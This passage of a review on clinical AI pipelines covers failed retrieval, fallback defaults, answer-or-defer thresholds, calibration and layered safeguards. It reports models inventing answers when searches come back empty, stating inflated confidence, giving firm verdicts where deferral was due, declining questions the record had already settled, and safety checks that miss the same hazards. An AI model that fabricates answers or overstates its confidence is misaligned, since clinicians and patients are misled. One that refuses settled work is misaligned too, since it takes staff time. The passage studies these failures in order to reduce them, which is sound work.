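The 8.1% rate for empty results in the test by Sethi and colleagues may understate this danger. The test used fictional names and values, so the model had no real knowledge to draw on. But its training data includes a great deal about apixaban, so answers from memory would be more fluent and often correct, which makes the outdated or wrong ones harder to spot.

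The researchers reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% with a small change to the instructions. They required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and told it to count empty and unreadable results as failures. Code can also read this line and hold any answer that lacks it, which is useful because nearly half of the answers without the line contained fabrications.

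Every tool call in that test failed, so the test could not measure how often the model would mark a good result as FAILED. The main results also come from a single model. A firmer safeguard would be to have code turn an empty result into an explicit error before the model receives it. Sethi and colleagues expect this to help but have not tested it. If the pipeline then lets the model answer from memory, the answer should state that the search found no source. Whether the model should answer at all depends partly on a confidence threshold.

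### The safe default depends on the task

The last option is to hand the case to a person. The patient's care continues in some form while that person decides, so the designers have to choose what happens in the meantime.

| Task | Default after a failure | Main risk of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Alert a clinician immediately | Less urgent patients take up staff time |
| New prescription | Place no order and set a deadline for a pharmacist's decision | The patient goes untreated |
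| Renewal | Leave the current prescription in place and request an urgent review | An unsuitable dose continues |
| Question about the literature | State that the search failed | The doctor has to look elsewhere |

In triage, waiting for complete information can be the most dangerous choice. *TriAgent* (2026) describes a research system for emergency patients with incomplete histories. The system sends the most urgent cases straight to an alert. For the others, it is not allowed to recommend delaying treatment until more information arrives and must instead give conditional orders, such as giving fluids if the systolic blood pressure is below 90, then reassessing. If a search for similar cases finds only weak matches, the system rewrites the query once and then marks the results as low confidence.

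The ban on holds came from a physician's review of an earlier version, in which 11 of 20 outputs put off a decision. In the new version, none of 1,000 outputs did, but code rewrites any remaining hold, so this result was guaranteed and doesn't show whether the conditional orders were right. The physician rated all 20 outputs reviewed from the new version acceptable, but they came from the same 20 cases that had exposed the problem.

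The larger test used records of 1,000 real emergency visits, with the triage nurse's urgency rating as the reference. A program turned each discharge note into a fragmentary account in the patient's voice. *TriAgent* identified 85.0% of the 334 critical cases. It rated 22.8% of all patients as more urgent than the nurse had and 11.5% as less urgent.

Two simpler systems built on the same language model found at most 14.7% of the critical cases. This comparison does not show how much the fallback helped, because *TriAgent* also uses a separate classifier, trained on 415,423 other visits, to set the urgency. That classifier received the vital signs measured at triage, so it had more information than the patient's account alone.

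Only 216 cases took the emergency route, so at least 68 of the critical cases the system identified went through the slower one. The median time was 64 seconds on the emergency route and 186 seconds on the other. No prospective study has yet tested the system with clinicians treating patients.

The same readiness to act would be risky in prescribing, where a wrong order can harm a patient who was stable. If the 82-year-old's creatinine is missing, the pipeline should not start, stop or change a drug by itself. It can still draft a conditional order for the doctor, with 2.5 mg twice daily if today's creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more and 5 mg twice daily if it is lower. The draft shows which test result to follow up, and the doctor places the order.

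### What staff need when a tool disappears

A handover works only if staff can do the job without the tool. Hospitals have learned what staff need for this from failures of their electronic record systems. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned shutdown that began at 2:00 a.m. and lasted about 90 minutes at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff had advance notice and two separate programs, one for looking up records, which 260 people used, and one for prescribing. They issued 22 orders, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete.

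An unplanned failure at a London teaching hospital went less smoothly. Critical care staff had to move prescriptions to paper, and pharmacists could not double-check every chart. A review of 47 patients found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, according to an abstract in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). Without a count from ordinary days, we cannot tell how many of the errors the failure caused.

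Longer outages are poorly documented. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a failure that lasted several days in a Swedish county of 457,000 people, and notes that the medical literature covers few major breakdowns. In *Electronic Health Record-Related Safety Concerns*, a survey of hospital staff, almost half of respondents rated a long outage as a severe risk.

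There is even less evidence about patients. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* includes one comparison in which patients exposed to record downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in the hospital after surgery. That comparison concerns whole record systems rather than AI pipelines, and the delays do not show whether more patients were harmed. The experiments on retries, repairs and status lines involved no patients, so nobody yet knows which fallback in an AI pipeline leads to the fewest injuries.

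An outage also removes safeguards that staff may rely on. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of laboratory experts in Austria, calls for tested procedures, a named person who decides whether work continues, and a check of the records afterward. For an AI pipeline, that means telling doctors when the dose check is off and giving them direct access to the label and the latest results. Once the laboratory feed returns, someone also has to check every draft written during the outage against the results that arrived late.

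## When should the system ask for more information or decline to answer?

Even when every tool works, the pipeline may have too little evidence to answer, or conflicting evidence. It can answer anyway, ask for more information, or abstain (withhold an answer). In a clinic, abstention usually leads to deferral, where a clinician takes over the decision.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, E the cost of a wrong answer and D the cost of deferring, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) × E on average. It is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p) × E < D, or

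p > 1 − D/E.

Suppose that deferring a dose question carries a loss of 1, for the pharmacist's time and the delay, and a wrong dose carries a loss of 20. The threshold for answering is then a 1 − 1/20, or 95%, chance of being right. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from deferring. An answer with a 98% chance has an expected loss of only 0.4.

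The threshold falls when the penalty for an error is lower or the penalty for deferring is higher. If a wrong answer to a question about the literature has a penalty of only 4, the threshold is 75%. The threshold for the dose question is also 75% at night if the wait for a pharmacist raises the penalty for deferring to 5. A hospital has to set these penalties for each task because they are inputs to the formula.

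The clinician who takes over may also be wrong, with probability h. The expected loss from deferring is then D + h × E, and the threshold becomes 1 − D/E − h. If the pharmacist is wrong 3% of the time, the 95% threshold drops to 92%.

### When stated confidence is too high

The pipeline has to estimate p, often by prompting the model to output its confidence. Suppose the model outputs 96% for each of 1,000 dose questions but gets only 85% right. Because 96% is above the threshold, the pipeline answers all 1,000, and 150 of the answers are wrong. Those errors produce a loss of 3,000 units, while deferring every question would have produced a loss of 1,000. If the 96% had been accurate, the loss from errors would have been only 800.

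Developers can correct this kind of overconfidence by checking how often past answers were right. If answers scored at 96% confidence were right only 85% of the time, the pipeline should treat that score as 85% and defer. The correction fails when a model's confidence scores are about the same for right and wrong answers, because no threshold can separate them.

### Risk at a given coverage

A more direct approach is to measure how many errors remain at each threshold. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) measure both coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones.

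In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for summaries of doctor–patient conversations and chest X-ray reports. Their method scores how well each sentence of a summary is grounded in its source. As a language model writes each word, it computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of its input. For each word, the method averages these weights across the model's layers, adds them up for each source sentence and keeps the largest total. A generated sentence's groundedness score is the average of these totals over its words. A low score means the model's attention was spread thinly, with no clear source for the sentence.

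The team tested the method on 3,000 sentences generated by HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a small medical model. They used another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether the source fully supported each sentence. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Sentences shown (coverage) | Fully supported | Not fully supported (risk) | Sentences shown without full support |
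|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.7% | 38.3% | 1,150 |
| 80% | 72.6% | 27.4% | about 660 |
| 60% | 76.8% | 23.2% | about 420 |
| 40% | 80.4% | 19.6% | about 235 |

Of the 600 sentences with the lowest scores, about 490 (82%) lacked full support. So did about 240 (40%) of the next 600 and about 180 (30%) of the 600 after that. Withholding a batch for review is worthwhile only if the share of its sentences that lack full support exceeds the burden of reviewing one sentence divided by the harm of showing one that lacks full support. If that ratio is one half, the hospital should withhold only the first 600.

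The score was much less useful for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. Withholding sentences raised the share that were supported from 62.2% to at most about 65%, and a simple comparison of embeddings detected unsupported sentences better than the score did. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to HuatuoGPT's medical training, but one model of each kind is too few to establish that. They also chose the best way of combining the word scores for each model using the same data they tested on, so both results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

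A well-grounded sentence, like an exact quotation, can still be wrong if its source is wrong or outdated. For example, a sentence that repeated the 82-year-old's old creatinine value would get a high grounding score.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a short list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to medical exam questions with a target of 90%. One version works as follows:

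1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will receive. The study set aside 30% of its questions for this.
2. For each question, take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
3. Sort the results and find the cutoff that about 90% of them do not exceed. With 99 questions, it is the 90th lowest.
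4. For a new question, calculate the same score for every option and keep the options at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the list keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the model gives 62% to apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily, 30% to 5 mg twice daily and 8% to no anticoagulant. Two options remain, so the pipeline should defer or ask for more information. If the probabilities were 97%, 2% and 1%, only the first option would remain and the pipeline could answer.

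The guarantee covers all questions together and does not apply separately to those with a single remaining option. For example, of 1,000 questions, 600 might have one remaining option and 400 might have several. If the right answer is missing from 90 of the single-option lists and 10 of the longer ones, the lists include it the guaranteed 90% of the time. But the pipeline answers only the 600 single-option questions, and 15% of those answers are wrong. Developers therefore have to measure the risk separately among the answers the pipeline gives.

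The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from those in the first step, as when a hospital tests the system on outpatients and then uses it in intensive care. The method needs a fixed list of options and the model's probabilities. Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release those probabilities.

### Do models abstain when a key fact is missing?

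The same study tested whether models abstain. It used about 2,000 exam questions in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without the most important fact, and one with both changes. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.

Adding the option to abstain increased the models' measured uncertainty more than removing the key fact did. Machcha and colleagues conclude that systems should offer the option explicitly. Part of the increase in uncertainty may come from the measure itself, since an extra option allows a longer list of remaining answers. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning had little effect on how often models abstained.

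Human annotators reviewed a small sample of answers by Qwen models to questions with a missing fact. They judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of 49 questions. The models abstained on five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. The instruction to make a best effort to select the correct answer may have discouraged abstention. A hospital that wants its pipeline to abstain should check that its own instructions do not discourage it.

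### Missing evidence, conflicting evidence and model uncertainty

A single confidence score cannot show why an answer is doubtful, and the reason determines what to do next.

| Problem | Example | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The record has no creatinine result from the past month | Order the test or ask for the result |
| Conflicting evidence | Two creatinine results from the same morning are 1.2 and 1.7 mg/dL | Repeat the test or have a clinician judge |
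| Model uncertainty | The record is complete, but the model gives a different dose in each run | Use a calculator or defer |

Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system that separates the first two problems. A language model breaks a claim or question into the conditions the answer depends on and marks the critical ones. A second model compares each condition with every sentence of evidence and labels the condition supported, contradicted or missing. For the 82-year-old, the critical conditions might be his age, a recent creatinine result and a passage about the right drug.

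However, the system's confidence score loses this distinction. For each condition, it subtracts the strongest contradicting evidence from the strongest supporting evidence. A condition with strong evidence on both sides might score 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as a condition with no evidence. The overall score is the largest gap among the critical conditions, in either direction. A well-documented age could therefore produce high confidence even with no creatinine result. For dosing, using the smallest gap would be safer, because one missing fact would then be enough to stop the answer.

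### Sixteen systems on real patient records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether agents recognize insufficient evidence. Clinicians wrote 25 audit questions, and the team applied each one to the records of 30 patients from one US medical center, making 750 cases. Each agent had to search the patient's notes, test results and orders, consult a set of guidelines, and answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous".

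One question was whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A "yes" requires at least one creatinine value that is 0.3 mg/dL or more above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. A "no" requires at least two values without such a rise, because a single test could miss the peak. If there are fewer than two values and no such rise, the correct verdict is lack of data. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the case is medically ambiguous because the usual creatinine thresholds do not apply.

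The 16 systems, which ran models from mid-2026, gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. About 150 of the 750 cases called for one of the two indeterminate verdicts. In those cases, the systems gave a firm "yes" or "no" 21.3% to 55.3% of the time. In the other cases, where the record settled the question, they wrongly declined 7.3% to 16.5% of the time. The table shows seven of the systems.

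| Model | Correct verdict | Correct without a prohibited shortcut | Firm verdict when deferral was due | Deferral when the record settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
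| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

Based on the published rates, GPT-5.5 gave a firm verdict in about 612 of 750 cases (82% coverage) and was wrong in about 128 of those (21% risk). With the illustrative penalties of 1 for a deferral and 20 for an error, its total penalty would be about 2,700, compared with 750 for deferring every case. The comparison is harsh because the team deliberately included many cases with incomplete or conflicting records, but the 21% risk is still about four times the 5% that these penalties allow.

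The clinicians had prohibited certain shortcuts in advance, such as relying on a billing code alone or treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Excluding verdicts reached this way lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most; about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a shortcut. It also gave the fewest unwarranted firm verdicts, so a system can abstain relatively well and still investigate poorly.

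Stated confidence was a reliable indicator of accuracy for only some systems. Chatrath and colleagues grouped each system's verdicts by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The gap was 4.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 9 points for GPT-5.5, but about 25 to 26 points for the three Gemini systems, which used only a few different confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73% of the time, so a gap that large suggests that it usually stated a confidence close to 100% and that a 95% confidence threshold would stop few of its errors.

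The verdicts the benchmark treats as correct are uncertain. Three models set them by majority vote, using detailed criteria from the clinicians. When clinicians reviewed a sample, they agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of 24 split ones. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 of the benchmark's 750 verdicts would differ from a clinician's. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves. GPT-5.5, which ranked first, was one of the three voting models.

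The tested agents did not see the detailed criteria. An agent that found a single normal creatinine result after a CT scan might reasonably answer "no", because the question did not include the requirement for two results. Some of the unwarranted firm verdicts may therefore have occurred because the agents had no way to know the rules. A hospital could avoid this problem by giving its agent the rules for sufficient evidence, or by having code check the easily stated ones, such as a minimum number of results.

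### The infection nobody tested for

One benchmark case concerned a patient with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, who was hospitalized with hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion that occurs when a failing liver lets toxins build up. The agents had to determine whether the record established what had triggered the confusion. The agents found real evidence of triggers. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026).

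The patient also had ascites, a buildup of fluid in the abdomen. When a patient with cirrhosis and ascites is confused, doctors need to sample the fluid, because an infection there is the most dangerous possible trigger of the confusion. Nobody took a sample, so the record did not show whether the fluid was infected, and the correct verdict was lack of data.

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm verdict, 12 of them "yes", with stated confidence from 78% to 100%. Seven systems ruled out the infection without a fluid result, based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the key test as missing, then answered "no" with 88% confidence. The other three systems chose the correct verdict, with confidence of 0%, 50% and 95%, but met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation.

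Answering "yes" is partly defensible because the patient did have likely triggers. But if the patient were still in the hospital, that answer could lead clinicians to stop looking before anyone tested for the infection. The most useful output would name the missing test and recommend doing it immediately.

### Repeated runs that agree on the same error

A pipeline can run the model several times and defer if the answers differ, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) simulated such a rule on 546 hospital admissions, with an agreement threshold of 0.90 across five runs. This approach takes several times as much computation as a single run, and it works only if wrong answers vary from run to run.

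The systems tested in *CliniCARE-Bench* often did not ask for more information or decline to answer when they should have. *CliniCARE-Bench* ran five systems three times each on 148 cases, a larger share of which were indeterminate than in the full set. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Wrong in a single run, on average | Same verdict in all three runs | Share of those verdicts that were wrong |
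|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 77% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27% | 80% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 76% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 78% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 69% | 30% |

The table shows that repeating a question can help identify some of these errors. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would reduce GPT-5.5's risk from 28% to 18%, at 77% coverage. That risk is still far above the 5% that the example costs allow. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that repetition will not reveal these errors, which is true of the ones a system makes every time.

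More reasoning did not help either. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from low to high reasoning effort increased its text per case by 72% but its accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is within the range of chance. Longer reasoning cannot supply a test result that is missing from the record, such as an analysis of abdominal fluid that nobody sampled.

### Asking for one more fact

If the patient is still available, a question or test may be better than either answering or deferring. Take an answer with a 90% chance of being right, where deferring costs 1 and an error costs 20. Suppose that asking for the patient's weight costs 0.1. In 80% of cases the reply raises the chance of being right to 99%, and in the other 20% it lowers the chance to 54%, so the pipeline defers. The average cost is

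0.1 + 0.8 × (0.01 × 20) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.46,

less than half the cost of deferring at once. The question is worthwhile only because the reply can change what the pipeline does. Asking for the 82-year-old's weight would only cause delay, because his age and creatinine already settle the dose.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether models make this choice well. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the facts about each of 50 synthetic patients, which gave 200 situations. The model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. It was not told how much information remained. If it asked, it chose a question from a list, received the answer from the patient's file, and then had to diagnose or defer.

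The three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra, did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the facts were shown, Gemini made a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen still asked for more information on about half of them. Some of the differences may come from the settings, because GPT ran with reasoning turned off and the other two used default settings.

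Yang and Wu also compared the facts Qwen requested with facts chosen at random. Across 105 requests, Qwen made 71 diagnoses after receiving the requested fact and 60 after receiving a random one. Of the 11 additional diagnoses, six were right and five were wrong. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that the requested facts made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate.

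Qwen also repeated the 200 situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask for more information prevented 14 of Qwen's 32 wrong diagnoses, but Qwen made other errors in their place. It also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses, and new correct diagnoses in other cases made up for only some of them. Its risk, the share of its diagnoses that were wrong, rose from 23% to 28%, while its coverage, the share of cases it diagnosed, fell from 69% to 54%.

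Part of the loss may come from the design of the test. When Qwen asked for more information and none was left, the run ended without a diagnosis. A real pipeline could tell the model that nothing more is available and let it decide, which might recover some correct diagnoses. The study also had no reference standard for when a model should ask or defer, so it measured the results of the models' choices but not whether each choice was appropriate.

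### The cost of abstaining too often

Abdaljalil and colleagues set the cost of abstaining to zero. Under the cost rule, that would raise the threshold to 100%, and the pipeline would answer only when it was certain. But in a clinic, abstaining delays treatment and takes up staff time, including time clinicians need for cases that warrant deferral.

Unnecessary deferrals outnumber warranted ones when few cases call for deferral. Claude Opus 5 deferred in 68% of the benchmark cases that called for it and in 10.5% of those that did not. Because a fifth of the benchmark cases called for deferral, this produced about 102 warranted deferrals and 63 unnecessary ones. If only 20 of every 1,000 cases in a hospital called for deferral, the same rates would produce about 14 warranted deferrals and 103 unnecessary ones. Staff who see seven unnecessary deferrals for each warranted one may stop reading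 them carefully.

A system can reduce this drawback by giving general information along with advice to see a clinician. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, by Zhang, Phan and colleagues, describes a pipeline that sorts patients' questions into three groups. The pipeline answers factual questions directly, adds a recommendation to consult a professional when the question concerns lifestyle or self-care, and declines questions about diagnosis or specific treatment. In a test on 109 questions, most of them written by GPT-3.5-Turbo from a patient education website, the sorting step identified all 26 questions that the system should decline, but its accuracy on the other 83 was 65%.

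The team designed the pipeline as a first step toward a chatbot for the hours when patients cannot reach a nurse. A patient who asks at night which heart failure medicines to take gets a message advising them to consult a professional. Declining is reasonable because the system has no access to the patient's record, but the patient may have to wait until morning for an answer. If the patient is asking because of a missed dose or a new symptom, the message should also explain how to reach urgent care.

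## Do several automatic safeguards protect better than one?

A pipeline can run a dose gate, a confidence threshold and a second model that reviews the draft, all before the doctor sees anything. If the safeguards miss dangerous drafts independently of one another, their miss rates multiply. For safeguards with sensitivities s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the chance that a dangerous draft gets past all of them is

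(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ).

Three safeguards that each catch 80% of dangerous drafts would together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%.

That calculation assumes the pipeline stops a draft whenever any safeguard flags it. False alarms accumulate under this rule because a harmless draft has to pass every check. A pipeline could instead stop a draft only when every safeguard flags it. This removes most false alarms, but a dangerous draft gets through if any safeguard misses it. The table applies both rules to 1,000 drafts, 10 of them dangerous, with two independent checks that each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

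| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous drafts caught, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% | 90% | 8.0 | 99 |
| Flag if either check fires | 96% | 81% | 9.6 | 188 |
| Flag only if both fire | 64% | 99% | 6.4 | 10 |

### Shared blind spots

Safeguards in the same pipeline often fail on the same cases. For example, a dose gate and a reviewing model would both fail if they relied on the 82-year-old patient's outdated creatinine value.

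Suppose that 15% of dangerous drafts contain an error that no check can detect from the data it receives, and that each check catches 80% of all dangerous drafts. One check misses 20%. Two checks together miss 15.3%, almost four times the 4% they would miss if their failures were independent. A third check lowers the figure only to 15.0%, and further checks on the same data cannot bring it below 15%.

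In general, if two checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and about 0.7 in the example above.

### Thirteen tools on 2,000 patient messages

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested combined safeguards on 2,000 real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message independently, without seeing any tool's output. They labeled 165 messages (8.2%) as containing hazards, such as signs of an overdose, a pregnancy complication or a metabolic emergency.

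Thirteen tools then classified every message. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run with and without retrieved examples, made up six of them. The other seven were a set of keyword rules and six tools trained on messages from the same service. The team's target for a tool to work without a physician was at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. For comparison, IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system, reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in the trial that supported its US authorization.

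No tool or combination met the target. The table shows some of the results. A tool that flagged 10% of messages at random would catch about 10% of the hazards, so the last column helps show whether a tool did better than chance.

| Tool or combination | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 97.0% | 9.3% | 91% |
| Trained controller, set to avoid misses | 93.3% | 8.8% | 91% |
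| Trained action recommender | 42.4% | 80.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 99.5% | 1% |
| At least 3 of the 13 tools | 68.5% | 57.5% | 45% |
| Controller and Claude both | 29.7% | 87.4% | 14% |

### Two leading models that miss the same hazards

Claude caught 49 of the 165 hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 53, but both models caught the same 39 (23.6% of all hazards). A system that flags a message when either model does would therefore catch 63 hazards, or 38%. The models' misses have a correlation of about 0.66. If the misses were independent, the pair would catch about 86 hazards, or 52%.

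GPT-5.5 was less effective on the hazards that Claude missed, catching only 14 of those 116 (12%) compared with 32% of all hazards. Gemini caught three hazards, all of which Claude had already flagged, so it added no protection to Claude's.

The models' false alarms also overlapped, so flagging when either Claude or GPT-5.5 raises an alarm gives a specificity of about 82%, compared with 75% if their false alarms were independent. Even so, the pair did no better than the action recommender alone, which caught 42% of hazards at 80% specificity.

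### Votes, cascades and a four-part guardrail

Basu and colleagues tried 217 ensembles, which combine the tools' votes or scores, but 202 of them were two ways of averaging scores, each tried at 101 cutoffs. The 13 votes also overlapped, since each language model voted twice, with and without retrieval, and two of the trained tools were the same controller at different settings. The best balance came from flagging a message when at least three tools flagged it.

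The team also tried 156 two-stage cascades, in which a second tool has to confirm the first tool's flag. The order of the tools does not change which messages both flag, so the cascades form only 78 distinct pairs. A pair can never catch more hazards than its less sensitive tool catches alone. Only two tools had a sensitivity above 80% at their standard settings, so only one pair could reach the target. That pair caught 91.5% of hazards but had a specificity of 16.7%.

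A cascade also gains little if its first stage flags nearly everything. When the controller screened messages before Claude did, the cascade caught the same 49 hazards as Claude alone and raised about five fewer false alarms.

A four-part guardrail drawn from published recommendations had the same problem. It combined a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieved examples and a trained classifier that had to agree with the language model. The team assumed that the content filter would let every test message through, so it had no effect. The language model, Claude with retrieved examples, caught 21.8% of hazards, and requiring the classifier to agree could only lower that figure. The guardrail's failure shows the harm of requiring agreement but is weak evidence about whether the four parts could work in another arrangement.

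### Retrieved examples that helped only on scripted messages

For the retrieval test, each language model received the eight most similar labeled messages from a collection of 1,280, including both hazards and harmless ones. The team ran the test on the real messages and on 41 cases written by physicians, 27 of them hazards. Each cell shows the count without retrieval, then with it.

| Model | Scripted hazards caught, of 27 | Real hazards caught, of 165 | False alarms on real messages |
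|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 → 27 | 49 → 36 | 237 → 151 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 → 27 | 53 → 43 | 252 → 205 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 → 20 | 3 → 4 | 10 → 37 |

A hospital that tested only the scripted cases would have adopted retrieval and then missed more emergencies with Claude or GPT-5.5. Basu and colleagues suggest that the engine found less informative examples for the real messages, 59% of which contained colloquial language, versus 20% of the scripted ones.

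The fall in false alarms suggests that retrieval also made the two models less likely to flag anything, hazardous or not. With retrieval, Claude missed 13 more hazards and raised 86 fewer false alarms, which is a poor trade if a missed hazard could be an overdose. The engine retrieved labeled messages rather than guidelines or drug labels, so the result may not apply to other kinds of retrieval.

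### How many messages clinicians would still have to read

The team also set a weaker target, at least 80% sensitivity with no minimum specificity, for a service in which clinicians review every flagged message. The paper highlights two arrangements that met this target.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
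| Logistic regression with a low cutoff | 85.5% | 28.2% | 729 | 12 |
| Flag if at least two of the 13 tools fire | 93.9% | 12.8% | 878 | 5 |

Neither arrangement would save clinicians much reading. The second would use the 13 tools together to send 878 of every 1,000 messages for review, catching about 94% of hazards. Reviewing the same number of messages chosen at random would catch about 88%. Hazards make up 8.8% of the messages in the review queue, compared with 8.2% of the whole inbox. Of the 244 messages the second arrangement would close without review, 10 were hazards. Clinicians would also overlook some of the hazards in such a long queue.

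Combining tools brought no advantage here either. The team compared all its single tools, ensembles and cascades to find the highest specificity at sensitivities of at least 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. A single trained classifier had the highest specificity at each level. Because the team used the test messages to make this selection, the selected classifiers would probably do slightly worse on new messages.

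### How far the Medicaid result extends

The trained tools were barely better than chance, which limits what the study can show about combining good safeguards. Given a random hazard and a random harmless message, the tools that produced a score ranked the hazard higher only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores follow bell curves, reaching 80% on both measures would take about 20 independent tools as good as the best of these. The team had 13, and they were far from independent.

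Each tool received a single message without any earlier conversation and could not ask the patient questions. All the patients belonged to one care network in three states, and they visited emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid. The language models ran with a single safety prompt, and a different prompt might have led them to flag more messages. Some of the shared misses may be labeling errors, since a harmless message that physicians labeled as a hazard would count as a miss for every tool that didn't flag it.

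Basu is affiliated with Waymark, the company that operates the network. The main finding does not favor Waymark, because its deployed system failed along with everything else. The paper's recommendation to use the controller as a first screen deserves more caution, because at its high-sensitivity setting the controller caught 93.3% of hazards by flagging 91.4% of messages.

### Models from different developers

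Models from different companies make overlapping mistakes, which limits the common remedy of combining them to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across developers, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

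Majority voting can do worse than choosing one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select that answer. On medical questions in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), voting among three models did slightly better than the best single model, scoring 78.9% compared with 77.7%.

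Retraining a model from a different random starting point adds even less variety than switching models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, among models that judge other models' answers, errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two such versions of one model, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

A reviewer helps when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks, whoever built it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from taking the reviewer from another model family. The largest gain, 10 points, came from a pair with the least similar errors, in which one model was reluctant to commit and the other was decisive, while the setup with the most similar errors gained 3 points. These results come from only six setups, so the pattern is a lead for developers to test on their own cases.

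In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) found that agreement between two models was reliable when they recommended self-care but unreliable when they recommended urgent review by a clinician. A pipeline that uses agreement as a safeguard should measure how reliable it is for each type of advice.

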